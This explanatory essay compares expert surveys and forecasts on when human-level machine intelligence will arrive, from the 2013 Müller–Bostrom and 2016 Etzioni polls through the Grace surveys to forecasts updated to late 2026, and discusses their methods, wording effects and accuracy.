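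AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) describes the method. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous one-question survey to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, and it quoted Bostrom's definition of the term as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. According to Walsh, they included Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig.

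| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| 10 to 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that more than 92% of the respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. The article's headline said that the experts did not see it as a threat to humanity. The article also quoted Fellows, and some of their remarks appear in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*. One Fellow expected to wait "centuries most likely". Another called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI.

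The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had answered Etzioni's poll, replied in the same magazine. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that Etzioni asked only about timing, not whether AI was a threat, and inferred a lack of concern from the long wait respondents expected. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They write that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

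Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, had asked about the impact of HLMI. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of the TOP100 respondents saw at least a 15% chance that it would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. At least 15 of the 29 therefore saw a substantial risk of a bad outcome, which the published means alone could not establish, because a few very pessimistic people could have produced them. The 15% covers moderately bad outcomes as well as catastrophe.

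Dafoe and Russell also say that the two sets of dates agree, and the TOP100 figures support this. Etzioni's 25 years ended in 2041. A straight line between the TOP100 medians of 10% by 2024 and 50% by 2050 gives HLMI a chance of about 36% by 2041. Superintelligence would presumably come later than HLMI, so its chance by 2041 must be lower. A researcher with those views who had to choose one of Etzioni's answers would have chosen "more than 25 years", as most of the Fellows did.

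Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016 and apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump. He said he had also apologised to Bostrom, who had accepted. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but still held that claims about AI risk should rest on data, which his article had provided. He did not answer the objection that his poll had no question about risk. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. The remaining disagreement is about how urgent the problem is, and is much narrower than the headline suggested.

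The two polls are hard to compare more closely than this because Etzioni's question did not specify a probability. One Fellow may have given the date by which they thought superintelligence more likely than not, and another the date by which they thought it nearly certain. The answer boxes were also broad, so a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to tick the same box as one who expected it in 3000. Walsh observes that the results look similar when Etzioni's question is matched with the 90% dates for HLMI, but he thinks the question is too ambiguous and the boxes too broad to support many conclusions.

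One real difference between the polls may be the share of people who answered "never". A quarter of the Fellows did, compared with 4% of the Müller–Bostrom respondents for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date. Etzioni may have reached sceptics whom Müller and Bostrom missed, but his poll asked about superintelligence, which is a much higher bar than HLMI. A Fellow could rule out superintelligence and still expect machines to do most human jobs.

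## How the survey compares with later surveys and forecasts

Researchers have answered similar questions many times since 2013, and most of the later polls put the 50% date after 2040. Katja Grace has led the longest series, which surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the next two. Walsh ran a separate survey in 2017, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran one in 2018. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes another from 2019. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the newest dates, which come from a standing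 panel of experts surveyed in April and May 2026.

| Survey | Asked | Respondents | Response rate | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 from four groups | 31% | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 conference authors | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Walsh | 2017 | 200 AI authors; 101 roboticists | Not reported | Same as Müller and Bostrom | 2061; 2065 |
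| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 164 conference attendees | 40% | 90% of paid tasks; 99% of paid tasks | 2043; 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 296 conference authors | 20% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 738 conference authors | 17% | Same as in 2016 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 conference authors | About 14% | Same as in 2016 | 2047 |
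| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | Expert panel | Standing panel | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than most professionals | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The 2023 response rate is an estimate based on Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which puts the number of invited researchers at about 20,000. Zhang and colleagues received 524 replies, but only 296 contained usable forecasts.

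The surveys used different milestones, asked for dates in different ways and invited different people. Some of these differences shift the predicted dates by decades, so the pattern in these dates may not mean that researchers became more cautious after 2013 and more confident again in 2023.

### What the machines have to do

In Grace's surveys, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom's definition covers only most professions and does not mention cost. A machine could meet their definition but fail the later one if there was a single job it couldn't do or if it cost more than the people it replaced. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is more demanding and that less demanding ones should produce earlier dates.

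Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the best idea of how much this matters, because they asked the same people about several thresholds. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could do 50% of the tasks people are paid for within 10 years (by 2028), 90% within 25 years (by 2043) and 99% within 50 years (by 2068). It mattered less whether one system had to do all the tasks. For 90% of tasks, the median wait was 32.5 years for a single broadly capable system and 25 years for a collection of narrow ones.

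Walsh's results don't fit this pattern. He used Müller and Bostrom's definition, and AI researchers gave him a date of 2061, the same date Grace's respondents had given the year before for a much harder milestone. Grace and colleagues call Walsh's question "almost identical to ours" and take the agreement as a sign that their result holds outside machine learning. But elsewhere in the paper they describe the definition Walsh used as less demanding than their own, so his date should have been earlier. Perhaps his respondents were more cautious, or perhaps many researchers have a rough date in mind for human-level AI and give it regardless of the exact definition.

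The wording affects the answers when the question is about occupations rather than tasks. Grace's surveys asked some respondents about HLMI and others about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey year | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
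| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the forecast date for occupations is 69 to 104 years later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers first, and then an occupation that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case first may well make full automation look further away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) offers another explanation, that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the 2023 form told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

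The Müller–Bostrom question was about professions, so it is hard to know whether to compare it with the 2023 question about tasks or the one about occupations. Its answer of 2040 is seven years earlier than the 2023 answer for tasks and 76 years earlier than the answer for occupations.

### Years, probabilities and averages

Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents three probabilities and asked for the matching years, as Müller and Bostrom had. They gave the other half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. Someone with consistent beliefs would describe the same probability curve either way, but in 2023 the 50% date was 17 years away for respondents who named years and 34 years away for those who named probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect. Nobody has shown which version gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues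 combine the two.

Seventeen years from 2023 is 2040, the same date as in the Müller–Bostrom survey, which also gave people a probability and asked for the year. If Müller and Bostrom had instead given the years and asked for probabilities, their respondents' answers would probably have implied a much later date.

The method of combining answers has less effect. Müller and Bostrom took the median of the raw years. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves for waiting times) to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves year by year and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. Suppose three people give 50% dates of 2030, 2040 and 2100. The median is 2040. If their curves are at 80%, 50% and 5% in that year, the average is 45%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% somewhat later.

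Zhang and colleagues instead take the median of each of the two numbers that define a gamma curve, which reduces the influence of extreme answers. When they applied this method to the 2016 data, they got a 50% date of 2058 instead of 2061. The choice of method affects the 10% and 90% dates more. Gamma curves always reach 100% eventually, so they can't represent the view that HLMI may never come.

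### Different respondents

In the 2016 survey, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. A survey with more respondents educated in Asia could therefore produce an earlier date even if nobody had changed their mind. Seniority and citation counts did not predict the answers, which suggests that Müller and Bostrom's choice of highly cited people did not by itself shift the TOP100 dates.

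Walsh also polled readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. Their median date was 2039, and he points out that the Müller–Bostrom respondents were closer to these non-experts than to his experts. This is true of the pooled date of 2040, but the TOP100 median of 2050 is exactly halfway between the readers and Walsh's AI researchers.

Grace's team took more care over non-response than Müller and Bostrom did. The 2016 invitation did not mention the subject of the survey, whereas the letter to the TOP100 group named Bostrom's book. The team also compared respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. This comparison can't show whether the two groups had different opinions about AI. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence,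 read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Hubert Dreyfus had made a similar objection to the Müller–Bostrom form.

The most reliable comparisons come from asking similar people the same question again. In Grace's surveys, the forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier by October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and the forecast date among the 49 whose answers they could match moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, that change could be due to chance.

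### Superintelligence and the impact of HLMI

Forecasts of what happens after HLMI have changed much less than forecasts of when it will arrive. In all three of Grace's surveys that have reported on this, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, the same as the pooled Müller–Bostrom answer. The median chance of this happening within thirty years was 50% in 2016, the same as the TOP100 group's answer in the Müller–Bostrom survey, and 60% in 2022 and 2023.

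The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in Grace's 2016 survey and 2% in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. Müller and Bostrom's 18% is a mean, so these lower medians don't show that researchers became less worried. Many were still worried in 2023, when between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

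### Is HLMI always a few decades away?

Müller and Bostrom had warned that predictions tend to put AI about 25 years away, no matter when people make them. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found some support for this in 2012. Over a third of the published predictions they had collected named a date 15 to 25 years ahead. If researchers choose such dates out of habit, a date of 2040 given in 2013 has little to do with the state of the technology. Subtracting the year of each survey from its median date is a simple test for this habit.

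| Survey | Asked | Years to median date |
|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | 50 |
| Baum and colleagues | 2009 | 31 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | 39 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2013 | 27 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 45 |
| Walsh, AI researchers | 2017 | 44 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 41 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 38 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 24 |

These waits are all "a few decades", but they range from 24 to 50 years, so the stricter claim about 25 years is wrong. Grace's surveys are the best test because the question stayed the same, and the wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. But among the 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues questioned again, the wait grew from 46 to 57 years.

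Even if the predicted wait for HLMI stayed the same from one survey to the next, that would not prove that the forecasters were careless. Suppose someone thinks that HLMI depends on one breakthrough, with a 2.7% chance of coming in any given year. The median wait is then 25 years, and it stays 25 years for as long as the breakthrough hasn't happened. That person should keep giving the same answer until the breakthrough happens or they learn something new.

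### Updating the survey to December 2026

The survey's pooled 10% date was 2022, and the TOP100 group's was 2024. Both have passed. AI systems now write software and solve famous mathematical problems, but no machine can do most human professions if physical jobs count. (Respondents who read the definition more loosely might disagree.)

The absence of HLMI by 2022 neither refutes nor confirms the survey's median estimate of a 10% chance by that year. Events correctly given a 10% chance fail to happen nine times out of ten. A sceptic who gave HLMI a 1% chance by 2022 assigned 99% to the actual outcome, while the median respondent assigned it 90%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1.

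Time has still changed what the survey's dates imply. On a straight line between the pooled 10% date of 2022 and the 50% date of 2040, the probability of HLMI by 2026 is

10% + (4 / 18) × 40% = 18.9%.

If HLMI has not arrived, we have to remove that 18.9% share and rescale the remaining 81.1% to 100%. The new median is the year in which the original line reaches 59.4%, which is 18.9% plus half of 81.1%. The line climbs from 50% in 2040 to 90% in 2075, so it reaches 59.4% in about 2048. The same calculation moves the TOP100 median from 2050 to 2053. On the updated pooled figures, HLMI has a 38% chance of arriving by 2040 and a less than 3% chance of arriving in 2027.

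This treats the pooled medians as one person's beliefs and updates them only on the fact that HLMI isn't here yet. That fact alone should make a person expect HLMI later than they did at first. But many forecasters think they see signs that HLMI is coming, and have moved their dates earlier.

### What forecasters expect now

In 2025, people moved their predicted dates for AGI later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026). *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes further revisions in November 2026, after a report from METR, a group that tests AI systems.

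The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the update's authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do.

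Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. This matches the Müller–Bostrom date for HLMI, but full automation is a much harder milestone, so even Erdil expects more from machines by 2040 than the median respondent did in 2013. By contrast, Legg's milestone leaves out physical work, and replacing AI researchers means mastering only one profession, so both could happen well before HLMI.

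Legg and the AI Futures forecasters have also spent years working on AGI, so the doubts about the AGI group's enthusiasm apply to them too. The Forecasting Research Institute's broader panel includes economists and policy researchers. Its milestone is AI that can outperform a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. With the 20% chance that they don't included, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047, also assuming that the panel agrees before 2100.

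### How good the forecasts have been

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts came closer but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. By September, the best score was already 94%.

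In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the institute's survey closed.

The largest error was in mathematics. According to Todd, over 1,000 researchers in Grace's 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's AI agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were closer, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

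These errors are only weak evidence that the same people's dates for HLMI are too late, because most of the forecasts were about tests and company revenue, while HLMI is defined by the ability to do jobs. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on that year's questions as people who expected it later, so accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show who is right about HLMI.

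The AI Futures Project overestimated the pace of AI progress, whereas most forecasters underestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July.
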